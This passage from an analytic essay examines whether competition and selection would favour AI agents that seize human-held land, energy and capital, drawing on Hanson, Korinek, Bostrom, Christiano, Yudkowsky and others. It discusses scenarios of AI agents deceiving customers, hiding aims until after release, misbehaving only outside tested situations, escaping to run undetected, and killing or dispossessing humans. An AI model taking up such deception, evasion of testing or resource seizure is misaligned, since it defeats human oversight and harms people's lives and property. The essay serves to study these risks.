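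These results count against part of Boudry and Friederich's reassurance. The agents were fully domesticated, since the simulated users controlled all the copying, but selfishness still won in large groups because each user judged agents by what they earned for that user. Cooperation survived in small groups because cooperators gained from one another's restraint. This offers little reassurance to people who own resources, since an AI agent that spares a human's land usually does not benefit other AI agents. A group of restrained agents would not outperform a group of takers unless the humans gave something in return.

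Which model selection favours can depend on the rules. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), language models decided how much to contribute towards preventing a shared loss. When the population was a single group playing together, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least relative to the others in its group, and groups reached the target less often than if the researchers had picked a model at random. Once the population reached seven or eight agents, selection instead favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite when the risk was moderate or high. The favoured model could also change when selection was weak or when the researchers removed a candidate.

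Earlier results were more encouraging. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and cooperative strategies usually came to dominate. In that game, two players meet repeatedly, so each can punish the other for defecting. Willis and colleagues note that such strategies are harder to apply in large anonymous groups. Humans who cannot retaliate against an AI agent are arguably in an even worse position.

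A model's trained habits can also run counter to what selection would favour. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), language models became more cooperative as payoffs grew, while a simulation that selected among fixed rules moved further towards constant defection. The paper presents this as a descriptive contrast between unlike things, not as a test. Still, it suggests that the behaviour of today's models tells us little about which of them would multiply if people chose which models to copy based on earnings.

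### When developers reject a model

Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to eliminate AI systems that show signs of selfishness, deceit or a desire for dominance. A developer might, for example, decide not to release a model after tests show that it deceives people and goes beyond its authorised tasks.

A developer that holds back a model until it passes tests for exceeding its authority selects directly against agents that do so, but it loses what the model would have earned in the meantime. Competition increases the loss, because customers who will not wait can buy from a less careful developer. A single short delay may cost little, but if every generation of models takes longer to pass, the developer will grow more slowly over the long term.

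Boudry and Friederich answer that competition has often made dangerous technologies safer. Airlines want passengers to trust them, and the security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing helped bankrupt Pan Am. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy, although early critics expected competition between providers to erode its safety standards. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate because it has many uses and engineers understand little of how it works inside.

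The airline comparison seems to fail for agents that take other people's property. Passengers pay for safe flights because they would die in a crash, whereas such an agent harms an outsider and may enrich the customer. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a nuisance to whoever deploys it, so developers have a commercial reason to reject it. They have no such reason to reject an agent that stays within its instructions while helping its owner take from others. Rejecting models that exceed their instructions would therefore select against disobedience but do little to select against taking. Regulators and courts would have to supply the rest of the pressure against taking, as they supplied some of the pressure for safety in nuclear power.

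Tests are also imperfect. An AI that understood how humans were choosing might hide its selfish aims until after its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that this presupposes the selfishness it is meant to explain. A Darwinian version would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the designers ever noticing and correcting it. This is a fair answer to the claim that selection would create scheming AIs from nothing, but an agent can survive selection without hidden aims if it misbehaves only in situations the tests do not cover. Ely and Szentes's slightly inefficient machines survive in much the same way, because their readings look normal.

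### A future that nobody chooses

Even if each developer plans ahead, the overall result may be one that nobody chose. This is Assadi's main reason for taking an evolutionary future seriously, and it also applies to Boudry and Friederich's suggestion that intelligent AI systems would plan their own evolution. If many such systems planned separately, each would have to account for what its rivals might do, and the combined result could be one that none of them wanted.

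Assadi names three things that could prevent such a future. A world government could ban practices that are profitable but unwanted, or many powers could agree to refrain from them. Failing both, a strong defence advantage could let each community ignore its competitors. The Andaman Islanders kept their way of life as foragers partly because farmers had no ships that could reach them. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these safeguards, its probability is at least

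P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defence advantage, given neither)

If each safeguard has a 50 per cent chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent. Getting that lower bound below 1 per cent would require about 80 per cent confidence that each safeguard will hold. Assadi does not defend any particular estimate, and would lower the result to allow for the chance that humanity dies out or loses control to AI first.

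The calculation depends on the assumption that competition will determine the outcome if all the safeguards are missing. If selection is weak or conditions keep changing, nobody may choose the future, but selection may not push it in any consistent direction either. AI could also make selection weaker. Assadi points out that AI systems need not age or die, that error correction could preserve their goals almost indefinitely, and that people might reset a system whose goals had drifted. Perfect copying prevents a lineage of restrained agents from producing agents that take resources, but it does not stop agents that already do so.

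### Agents that own what they earn

AI agents already vary and inherit traits in a loose sense, because companies deploy many different agents and derive new ones from old ones. People can, however, change an agent's restraint at any update. Agents also spread at different rates, since customers adopt some much more widely than others. But the argument that selection favors agents that take resources from humans also requires that the more resources an agent gains, the more similar agents follow it.

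Boudry argues that a deployed language model today has no stake in whether it deceives someone successfully, because its future copies do not depend on the result. That claim is too strong if deception helps a model win business. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* describes a bidding contest, built by Ying and colleagues, in which agents that rewrote their own instructions came to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts by doing so. Still, when an agent earns money today, the money normally goes to a company, and people there decide whether to spend it on more copies of that agent, on another model or on something else. If an agent seized a power plant, the company that owns the agent would grow, but the agent's type would spread only if the company chose to buy more of it.

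Agents could complete this loop themselves if they controlled money and computers, paid their own running costs and decided what to copy. An agent could have that control without legal title, for example if a company's human directors approved everything the agent proposed, or if it escaped and could keep using computers undetected. The agents in the simulated market had balances and could go bankrupt, but the experimenters did the copying.

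Companies, however, already own property and reinvest their profits. Competition could therefore favour companies whose agents take from outsiders, as in the example of Alder and Birch, even if every agent stays under its owner's control. Managers can change policy quickly, so a company's restraint may not last long enough for differences in growth to matter. Taking could spread faster by imitation, because a restrained company can copy a successful taker long before the taker outgrows it.

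## Population growth and the income of human owners

A company that imitates a rival's successful AI agent needs only the software and some computers to run it on. The number of AI workers could therefore grow about as fast as factories can build computers, which is far faster than any human population can grow. Most economic writing on this prospect predicts very low wages and very high incomes for whoever owns land, energy and machines, even though it assumes that nobody steals anything.

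Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. In a *Malthusian equilibrium*, population has grown until income per member only covers the cost of existing. Rich countries left that state because their output grew faster than their population. AI workers could bring it back, because they can be copied in minutes and their population could therefore grow faster than output.

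### How copying lowers wages

*If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994) examines a world in which uploads, which are software copies of particular human brains, arrive before human-level AI. That order now looks unlikely, but the argument applies to any worker that can be copied.

Hanson imagines an upload who practises contract law and is deciding whether to allow a copy of herself. The copy would have to find its own clients and pay for its own computer. She agrees if it could earn enough for a life she considers worth living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even buy its computer with a loan and pay it off. She keeps agreeing to new copies until the wage falls to her minimum. Even if most lawyers refuse to be copied, a few willing ones are enough to bring the wage down that far. The others must accept the new wage or leave the trade.

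Suppose an AI lawyer costs $10 a day to run and human lawyers charge $500. An owner who runs one more copy gains nearly $490 a day, so competing owners add copies until a day's legal work costs little more than $10. Training adds little to this when its cost is spread over many copies. In Gizmodo's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans*, Hanson puts the wage at the hardware cost, plus the training cost divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the job. A $10 million training bill spread over a million copies comes to $10 each.

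Hanson expects this process to change values as well as wages, because the workers who multiply are those willing to work for the least. Over many generations, selection favours lineages that earn the highest long-term return on their spending, including spending on new copies. Lineages whose members make copies just for company grow for a while and then run out of money.

Restraint is also harder to afford in a population of agents whose income only just covers their running costs. Restraint that costs an agent 1 per cent of its income would put it out of business there, whereas an agent with plenty of surplus would only grow slightly more slowly.

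### Wages and rents

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, adds land and energy to the model. In the simplest version, output is

Y = F^α · L^(1 − α)

where F is the supply of land and energy, which nobody can increase, and α is the share of income that goes to its owners. L is total labour, human and machine together, with each worker weighted by productivity. Under competition, the AI population grows until one more AI worker would add only its own running cost, c, to output. If an AI worker does the work of k humans, a human's wage is then c/k. An AI worker that costs $10 a day and replaces five people would hold human wages at $2 a day.

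Suppose that α is one fifth, human labour is already a negligible part of the total, and the running cost of an AI worker halves. Once the AI population has adjusted, there are 32 times as many AI workers and 16 times as much output. Human wages have halved, while the owners of land and energy collect 16 times as much rent.

This version treats human and machine labour as interchangeable, and economists disagree about when, or whether, that will be true. In Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), wages depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If there are always enough tasks too complex to automate, wages may rise forever. According to Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, technical progress could keep wages steady or rising for some time, but it is highly plausible that they will fall below subsistence once land and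 energy become the main constraints. *Wages under superintelligence* gives a different reason for low wages. If AI gets more out of every machine than a human could, humans can't afford to rent machines and earn only what they can make without them.

People might still pay extra for a human nurse or musician. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* doubts that this would keep labour's share of income high, partly because many other goods will also stay scarce and compete for the same money.

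### Rich owners and poor machines

In "Of horses and men", part of chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom reaches much the same conclusion. According to *Superintelligence 17*, human workers earn roughly the price of their machine substitutes, and all the income goes to capital. People without capital depend on charity or redistribution, though a small fraction of the owners' wealth might be enough to help them. The prediction assumes strong protection of property, little regulation, and cheap substitutes that arrive quickly.

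Hanson's assumptions are more demanding. Before wages fall, people must have spread their savings over many kinds of capital, including shares in the firms that lend to uploads, and the uploads must repay those loans. If both conditions hold, Hanson writes, "You could stop working, yet get richer and richer." He suggests that lenders could discourage default by refusing credit to any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted. He thinks uploads are unlikely to seize capital if they live under the same laws and institutions as everyone else.

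In his later book *The Age of Em*, humans also live comfortably on the margins of a society of hard-working emulations. *What the Future Holds* summarizes this as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", where Simon is Julian Simon, an economist who was optimistic about population growth.

All the surplus in such an economy goes to owners, which makes human ownership an obvious target for AI agents. They cannot reinvest the rent that humans consume or spend it on more copies. In Korinek's model with α = 1/5, AI agents that owned the land and spent all the rent on running copies could support about three times as many AI workers as they could under human landlords.

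AI workers would not necessarily want to take resources from humans. A 2016 Econlib critique of Hanson's book suggests that employers would mostly copy humble workaholics who are content to serve. Selecting workers for low cost does not in itself select for a tendency to take resources, and an owner who decides which workers to copy can pick obedient ones. However, obedient workers could still take resources from other people if their owner told them to.

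Korinek also derives a general "iron law", which says that if AI agents keep getting more productive, human wages and the number of humans both fall towards zero. He gives three exceptions. Humans survive if AI agents have no property rights, so that humans keep everything beyond the agents' upkeep, if AI agents have no use for any of the land, energy or other fixed resources that go into human necessities, or if AI agents need some good that only human labour can produce. The law seems to assume that humans gradually lose their land once AI agents can own things. In the simple version above, humans who kept even a small fixed share of the land would earn ever more rent and be in no danger of dying out.

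### Dilution without theft

Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, distinguishes two ways AI agents could gain command over resources. They could gain them within the market by being more productive or more patient than humans. This leads to *dilution*, in which an owner's share falls because others' holdings grow faster. AI agents could also expropriate resources outside the market, either by force or by using their superior intelligence to extract money they had not earned.

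Suppose humans and AI agents start with 100 units of capital each, and all capital earns 20 per cent a year, compounded continuously. AI agents reinvest everything. Humans spend a quarter of their return, or five percentage points, and reinvest the rest. After about 14 years, humans have 800 units and AI agents have 1,600. Human wealth has halved relative to AI wealth, although nobody has taken anything and humans are eight times as rich. AI agents could have reached the same ratio on the first day by seizing a third of the humans' capital, which would have left humans with 67 units.

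After a century, humans would have less than 1 per cent as much wealth as the AI agents. But this dilution requires human spending to rise in step with human wealth. If humans kept spending 5 units a year, as they did at the start, their wealth would level off at 75 per cent of the AI agents' wealth.

In *Machine intelligence and capital*, Christiano describes the same mechanism with values in place of people. Owners whose values favor spending now hold a shrinking share of resources, until patient owners control nearly everything and the distribution stops changing. He argues that this hasn't happened so far largely because people are the most important resource and nobody can own the next generation of them. Investors can, however, own future generations of machines.

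In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) apply similar reasoning to inequality among humans. As long as production needs workers, extra capital lowers the return on capital and raises wages, which limits how much richer the biggest savers can become than everyone else. Full automation removes this limit, so nearly all wealth ends up with the people who were richest at the start, saved the most, took close to the right amount of risk, and bound their heirs to do the same. An AI agent with no household to support could easily save more than any of them.

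Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a global, progressive tax on capital. They also suggest a minimum rate of spending, like the one American foundations already face, to stop determined savers' wealth from outgrowing everyone else's. Such a rule would directly affect the five-point gap in the example if it applied to AI agents. Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) disputes the essay and separates its claim that labour's share of income will go to zero from the claim that only such a tax on capital could then contain inequality. Another response, *Dos Capital*, argues that economic arguments about AI often leave their key assumptions unstated.

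The example assumes that humans can earn the same return as AI agents. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* gives several reasons to doubt this. In an industrial revolution, most of the growth happens in new firms, and outsiders often cannot buy into them. Some of these firms need little outside money because they can start small and grow by reinvesting profits. Managers also know more than shareholders do, and AI managers would know much more. Even humans who saved all their income might therefore fall behind AI agents.

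### Whether titles would last

The post *Biological humans and the rising tide of AI* argues that dilution would not stay peaceful, because keeping biological humans alive becomes a less profitable use of resources over time, and property rights fail when the gains from violating them are large enough. Its examples are farmers who drove out nomads and English landlords who enclosed common land. It also argues that AI agents need not fear that robbing humans will lead to robbing each other, because they gain less from taking one another's resources and can get most of that gain by sharing improvements. Humans who became uploads to live more cheaply might still be wasteful compared with AI designed for efficiency.

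Two historical examples can't establish a general rule, and the post does not specify how large the gains must be. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains more fully why protection might weaken. States now look after their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, soldiers and officials. A government funded by oil needs its citizens less and tends to be less accountable to them. AI could put every government in that position, with AI firms providing the revenue and machines doing the work of police officers and clerks. The value of a land title depends on the state's willingness to enforce it, and human owners would then rely on a state that had little need for them.

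Oil states show that a government can become less responsive to its citizens, but many of them also hand out money to keep important groups loyal. Their soldiers are still human and can refuse orders. An automated state would lack that check, so the comparison may understate the danger.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment could happen without any theft if AI agents outbid humans for land, energy and raw materials. This would hurt tenants and people who buy their food, but enrich human landowners who are willing to sell or let. Landowners would become vulnerable too if the rules changed. If a government started to tax land at nearly the rent a data centre would pay, an owner who lets to data centres could pay the tax out of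 the rent, but a family living on its own plot would have to leave.

Redistribution would not necessarily make people safer. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government which taxes AI firms and pays everyone an income gains leverage over the people who depend on that income. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* warns that if human owners confiscated the entire surplus of AI agents, the agents would have a clear reason to unite against them. Letting the agents keep some of the surplus would give them less reason to revolt, but whatever they kept could grow and dilute the humans' share.

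Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They suggest that political power can rest on the ability to destroy as well as on being needed for production, and that the ability to destroy may stay widespread. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied in a comment that biological weapons mainly threaten humans, not states that run on machines. If the threat did work, governments would have a motive to reduce the number of people who could make it. This seems the stronger argument, since people who can protect their property only by threatening a catastrophe give everyone else a reason to disarm them.

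*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. But if a decline in human institutions also disrupted chip factories or power grids, the AI population would grow more slowly.

### The cost of supporting humans

The usual reply to fears about human property is that supporting humans would take a shrinking share of output. Suppose an AI group spends a fixed amount on human consumption, equal to 10 per cent of its initial income, and reinvests the rest. A rival reinvests all its income. If both start at the same size and earn the same return, the first group ends up at 90 per cent of the rival's size and stays there. If it instead paid 10 per cent of its income every year, it would grow more slowly than the rival and keep falling further behind.

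While growth continues, this is a strong reply to the claim that competition forces AI agents to starve humans. The reply is weaker for land. In Korinek's model, long-run output is proportional to the supply of land and energy, so if humans keep a tenth of that supply out of production, output is a tenth lower, however rich the economy becomes. How much land and energy people need, and when these become scarce, then matters more than how much people spend.

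Land and other natural resources earn only about 5 per cent of world income today, according to Trammell and Patel, and that share shows little sign of rising. They expect it to approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories one day fill the planet, but think it may stay low for a long time. While the share is low, most of what AI agents could take from human owners would be machines and financial claims, and the agents could build more machines themselves.

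### What could keep the population down

Copying would stop early if hardly any worker thought a copy worth making at the going wage. Hanson expects selection to erode this limit, because copies of the few workers who demand the least would soon make up most of the population. If someone owns an AI worker, the worker's wishes may not matter, since the owner profits from every copy that earns more than it costs. An owner with a monopoly could limit the number of copies to keep prices up. Hanson suggests that families of copies might do the same by deciding jointly how many to make, though this would work only until a competing family entered the same trade.

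In Bostrom's discussion, the effect of population growth depends on where new AI agents get their resources. If they all draw from a common pool, the lineages that copy themselves fastest collect the most, and the population grows until resources run short. If each new agent's resources come from its parent, a lineage that multiplies divides only its own wealth. A basic income for humans alone would therefore be much safer than one that included AI agents. But requiring parents to provide for their copies protects inherited wealth but not wages. A copy that earns more than its running cost needs nothing from its parent, so owners would still add workers until wages fell to that cost.

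New territory relieves population pressure only temporarily. A reader of *Superintelligence 17* points out that the volume of space within reach grows at most with the cube of time. Between the tenth and twentieth year of an expansion at constant speed, that volume grows eightfold, while a population that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold.

Governments could ban or tax copying. Hanson preferred a tax, with the proceeds going to those who lose from the change, because a ban would fail unless nearly every country joined it, and might fail even then if people copied in secret. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* proposes a narrower rule against AI populations that can replicate, trade and support themselves independently. Such a rule would let humans keep the surplus, which is the first of Korinek's exceptions, but it would not limit the number of obedient AI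 workers or keep wages up. Korinek also lists a guaranteed subsistence income, a "human reservation" of property that only humans may hold, and efforts to steer technology.

Kulveit and colleagues favour limits on what AI agents may own, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps. The more a limit reduces output, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries that adopt it may fall behind countries that don't. Fast growth makes this worse. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment into the other country, that country has twice as much of the capital as the first after about a decade at an interest rate of 5 per cent, and after one year at 100 per cent.

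## What leaving human-held resources alone costs, early and late

AI agents would give up almost nothing by sparing Earth once they can use the whole output of the Sun, but they could give up a great deal by sparing what humans own while nearly all factories and power stations are still on Earth. People who disagree about whether AI agents would leave humans alone often seem to have different periods in mind.

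### When Earth is a tiny part of the total

Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* that if AI agents surrounded the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a cloud of orbiting solar collectors dense enough to catch nearly all its light, leaving a gap for Earth would reduce their income by that same fraction. Slowing their growth by so little would make a negligible difference even over the 117 doublings it takes to reach the output of every reachable star.

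Keeping people alive without keeping Earth as it is would take even fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, or about two parts in a million billion of the Sun's output.

The living world is also a poor source of fuel compared with the Sun. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares recalls an old calculation that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. On that figure, burning the whole biosphere would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, which the Sun gives off in less than a thousandth of a second.

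In his comment under the essay, Christiano guesses that killing humans would add between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion to the resources an AI could get. Most of that gain would come from saving time. Developing industry as fast as possible would wreck the human habitat, and keeping Earth livable would delay that development by "more like a month than a year". Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives similar figures, with a delay of probably less than a month and a loss of well under a billionth of long-run resources.

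A month's delay loses little because the expansion of the universe shrinks the reachable region slowly. Sandberg puts the edge of that region at about 4.7 billion parsecs, or 15 billion light years. Each year of waiting brings the edge about one light year closer, as expansion carries the galaxies just inside it out of reach. A month's delay therefore loses about one part in 60 billion of the reachable volume, which falls within Christiano's range.

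### Whether slight concern would be enough

Yudkowsky accepts that an AI could spare Earth by giving up only the tiny fraction of the Sun's light that reaches it, but he argues that this protects humans only if the AI already wants them to have that light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion, is $77. Arnault will not send $77 to a stranger for a purpose he doesn't care about. He could afford about two billion gifts of that size, but there are far more than two billion things he might spend the money on.

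Some AI agents might be content with a few gigawatts and never build a Dyson swarm. Yudkowsky replies that developers would select against such agents because ambitious systems earn more. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its developer would call it a failure and build another. In a multipolar world, one ambitious agent is enough for this argument to hold, unless the other agents stop it.

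Christiano agrees that an AI completely indifferent to humans would probably kill everyone, but he thinks such indifference is far from certain. Sparing humans would take so small a share of an AI's resources that even a very weak preference for sparing them would outweigh the gain from taking what they have. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and human societies willingly spend much more than that on protecting the environment or honouring gods that most people think don't exist. Minds tend to have many messy preferences, and an AI would have dealt with humans from the beginning, so he finds it hard to be confident that none of its preferences would concern them. He could see the chance that an AI cares about humans in this way being as low as 50 per cent, but not as low as 10 per cent. However, an AI might instead slightly prefer humans dead.

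Soares thinks that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He grants a moderate chance that an AI would care about something rather like humans. But he expects such an AI to build an improved version of whatever it cared about and let the originals die, just as people who protect nature might still redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals. The main question is therefore whether a weak, accidental preference would attach to the people now alive or to something an AI could make better from scratch. Nobody has tested this on an AI powerful enough to make such a replacement.

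Soares also describes a motive for killing humans that is unrelated to resources. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and it may be easier to kill them than to watch them. A commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use few resources compared with feeding the humans.

Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI would have at least slight concern for human survival at perhaps 85 per cent, and the chance that this concern would exist and be enough to save most people from industrial expansion at around 70 per cent. Some of the concern would be indirect, for example if aliens might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive. A reader who shared much of the reasoning put the chance that an AI would care even a little at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Sparing humans would take few resources, but experts' guesses differ so widely that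 we can conclude little from that alone about whether an AI would do it.

Even if an AI's slight concern for humans saved their lives, it might not save their property. Preserving Earth takes more resources than keeping people in a shelter while industry boils the oceans, and a shelter takes more than scanning people's brains and running them as software. Redwood Research suggests that the software option might take only a trillionth of an AI's resources. An agent with very weak concern for humans has every reason to choose the option that takes the least. People would lose their land under both the shelter and software options, so the small amount of resources needed to keep humans alive is a much better reason to expect them to survive than to expect them to keep what they own.

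Redwood Research also lists conditions under which an AI's slight concern for humans would fail to protect them. The AI might be so impatient that even a month's delay matters greatly to it, or it might never get round to such a minor aim. Many AIs might also be caught in an industrial race they cannot coordinate to stop, where any AI that spared humans would lose a large part of its resources. Such a race could hardly happen once everyone has a Dyson swarm, but it could happen earlier.

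### Before there is industry in space

Factories, power stations, refined metals and launch sites are all on Earth today, and humans own nearly all of them. Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 at full load would take about 30 gigawatts. That is about the peak demand of New York State, but only about 0.15 per cent of all the power humanity uses. Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and the rest of the data centre.

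AI's share is growing quickly. Since 2024, the computing capacity that chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) reports that data centres' power needs have roughly doubled every year. On that trend, AI data centres in the United States could need 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade, compared with an average of 120 gigawatts for all American industry in 2025. If AI's power use kept doubling every year from 30 gigawatts, it would pass all of humanity's present consumption in less than ten years. No one knows whether the trend can last that long, but AI agents would need much more energy than they have now well before they could get it from space.

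The gain from taking human assets depends on how large they are compared with what the taker already has. Suppose an agent holds resources A and takes human assets H, which work as well for the agent as its own do. Its holdings grow by a factor of 1 + H/A, which would otherwise take log₂(1 + H/A) doublings. With a doubling time of D,

time saved = D · log₂(1 + H/A)

If resources double every year, the gain falls from years to seconds as the agent grows.

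| Human assets compared with the agent's own | Time saved by taking them all |
|---|---|
| 100 times as large | 6 years 8 months |
| Equal | 1 year |
| A hundredth | 5 days |
| A millionth | 46 seconds |

Small agents give up the most, relative to their size, by leaving human-held resources alone. Suppose ten equal AI agents together hold as much as humans do. If one of them takes everything that humans own, it becomes eleven times its former size, and the other nine would need about three and a half years to reach that size if they doubled every year. But a small agent may be too weak to take much, so the agents with the most to gain are not always the ones best able to act.

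Some human assets would be particularly valuable because new ones take time to build. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) calculates how fast a fully automated economy could grow, using American government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others. With only 2017 production methods, physical output could double about once a year, but growth would start more slowly because the world has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. During that time, an agent that took over working power stations and machine shops could expand while its rivals waited for new ones.

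Energy also limits growth because a solar panel takes time to generate as much energy as was used to make it. *The AI industrial explosion, part 4* explains that this delay caps the growth of any economy that runs on solar panels, even if nothing else is scarce. If the delay is one year, the number of panels can't double faster than about every eight months. An AI agent that seizes an existing power station avoids the delay.

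### The limits of a livable planet

Agents could also damage human-held land without occupying it. Christiano thinks the by-products of rapid industry are more likely to endanger Earth's climate than a Dyson swarm is, and waste heat is the hardest of these to avoid because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. After ten doublings of humanity's present power use, machines on Earth would release about 2×10¹⁶ watts. If that energy came from nuclear fusion or another source that adds to incoming sunlight, it would warm the planet by roughly 10 °C, not counting any effect of greenhouse gases. After six doublings, the warming would be well under 1 °C. An agent that cared about human land would therefore have to stop expanding on Earth several doublings before a rival that didn't, and would fall behind unless it could continue in space.

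Agents would face the choice sooner with fossil fuels. Binder expects that an automated economy could run on coal and gas for a long time, and that climate damage would be a problem before supplies ran out. At today's costs, doing without fossil fuels would lengthen the economy's doubling time from about one year to nearly two. If it were two years, an agent that refused to burn them would be a month behind its rival after two months. After six years, it would be three years behind and an eighth of its rival's size.

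Christiano's estimate of a month looks too low for this early stage, unless the stage is very short or clean energy becomes much cheaper, both of which are possible. Binder deliberately holds technology fixed, while Christiano is considering AI systems that may be constantly inventing better technology. Still, the comparison shows that a lasting rule about pollution could set a restrained agent back more than leaving human property untouched would.

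Companies already face a small version of this trade-off. Elon Musk's company xAI hastily installed gas turbines that reportedly lacked pollution controls to power its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis. According to Ostrovsky, the turbines let xAI bring the 140-megawatt centre online in 122 days. Ostrovsky also reports that researchers at the University of Tennessee found a spike in nitrogen dioxide, which can worsen lung disease, in nearby neighbourhoods. The company saved time, and residents kept their homes but breathed worse air.

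### What a month costs under competition

If one of two equal agents loses time d while the other keeps growing, it falls to 2^(−d/D) of the other's size, where D is the doubling time. How far Christiano's one-month delay would set back a single agent therefore depends on how fast the agents are growing.

Forecasts of the doubling time vary widely. Robot production now doubles about every three years on average, according to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?*. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson extrapolates from the beginnings of farming and industry, which each made growth much faster, and suggests that another such change could cut the economy's doubling time to two weeks. *The industrial explosion* argues that microscopic robots could eventually copy themselves in a few days or weeks.

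| Doubling time | Basis | Relative size after losing a day | After losing a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Robot production now (Epoch AI) | 99.9% | 98% |
| 1 year | Full automation, 2017 methods (Binder) | 99.8% | 94% |
| 2 weeks | Extrapolation from history (Hanson) | 95% | 22% |
| 3 days | Microscopic robots (*The industrial explosion*) | 79% | 0.1% |

Some of these combinations of delay and doubling time are more plausible than others. Christiano says that the delay depends heavily on how AI development unfolds, and that people who expect development to be extremely fast should think of the delay in hours or days. If the delay shrinks in step with the doubling time, the agent falls behind by about the same proportion. An agent that loses a month while doubling every year ends up at about 95 per cent of its rival's size, and so does one that loses a day while doubling every fortnight.

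However, some delays depend on people and would not shrink. A court case or the relocation of a city's population takes months however fast robots multiply. If a restrained agent has to wait for human owners to decide, it loses more from each week of waiting as growth speeds up. Restraint would be much easier to keep if it only required the agent to build elsewhere, rather than wait for an answer.

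### Why an early lead may last

An agent that is 95 per cent of its rival's size has lost little unless the two later race for new territory. In Sandberg's analysis of such a race, the richer group arrives first everywhere if launches are visible and neither group has reached a limit on speed. The poorer group can try to reach a few valuable targets first by sending fewer, faster probes. If the richer group notices, it can do the same and still arrive first, but it then has to give up some other targets for a time.

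Secrecy is therefore the poorer group's best hope. Sandberg expects sensible rivals might wait to launch until technology has stopped improving, since later probes can overtake earlier ones. By then only resources would matter, so the poorer group does better to launch early and in secret. It would also be permanently safe if it could settle somewhere that the expansion of the universe had put beyond its rival's reach.

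A limit on probe speed would help the poorer group more. Fast probes collide with interstellar dust and gas, so beyond some speed, using more energy to go faster is pointless. Once both groups reach that limit, neither has an advantage, and which probes survive is a matter of chance. The probes would also take few resources by cosmic standards. By Sandberg's figures, the mass and energy of one solar system could send more than 5,000 tonnes of probes to each star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of the speed of light. An agent with a twentieth of that could still send more than 250 tonnes to each. A restrained agent that falls well behind on Earth might therefore still compete for distant stars, provided it gets a secure share of the solar system.

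It might not get that share. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* argues that building a Dyson swarm favours whoever starts first, because collectors power the mining that produces more collectors. In one published plan, builders mine 99 per cent of the material in the last four years of a 31-year project. The essay estimates that a builder's collecting area grows about 80-fold in the first four years after this cycle begins. If the first builder spent $500 million to get started, a rival who noticed four years later would need to spend $40 billion to match it. Collectors orbiting closer to the Sun could also shade a rival's.

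A four-year lead is much longer than the delay anyone expects sparing humans to cause, though. At the same average growth rate, a rival that started one month late would have about 91 per cent of the leader's collecting area. One commenter also doubted that any group with the necessary technology would let a rival start a year ahead. If several groups start at nearly the same time, small differences in restraint could still affect who gets the closest orbits, but none would begin with an overwhelming lead.

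Hanson's model of the frontier describes a much later period, after hundreds of thousands of years of settlement. Colonists travel between "oases", which might be stars or comets, each with a limited supply of resources that they can use quickly. A colony grows from a small seed, builds up its industry and sends out more seeds, of which on average only one survives to found another colony. Those who arrive first take the best places. Latecomers get poorer ones and devote more to searching and fighting, so they fall further behind and only the fastest stay at the leading edge.

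Even slight differences in speed can therefore decide who settles new territory. But respect for human property slows an agent only where humans own something. Humans own nothing at a distant star, so colonists who respect human property can travel there just as fast as those who don't. On Hanson's frontier, colonists who stop to enjoy what they find lose out to those who don't, but restraint would be a disadvantage only if humans held claims to distant stars and some colonists honoured them.

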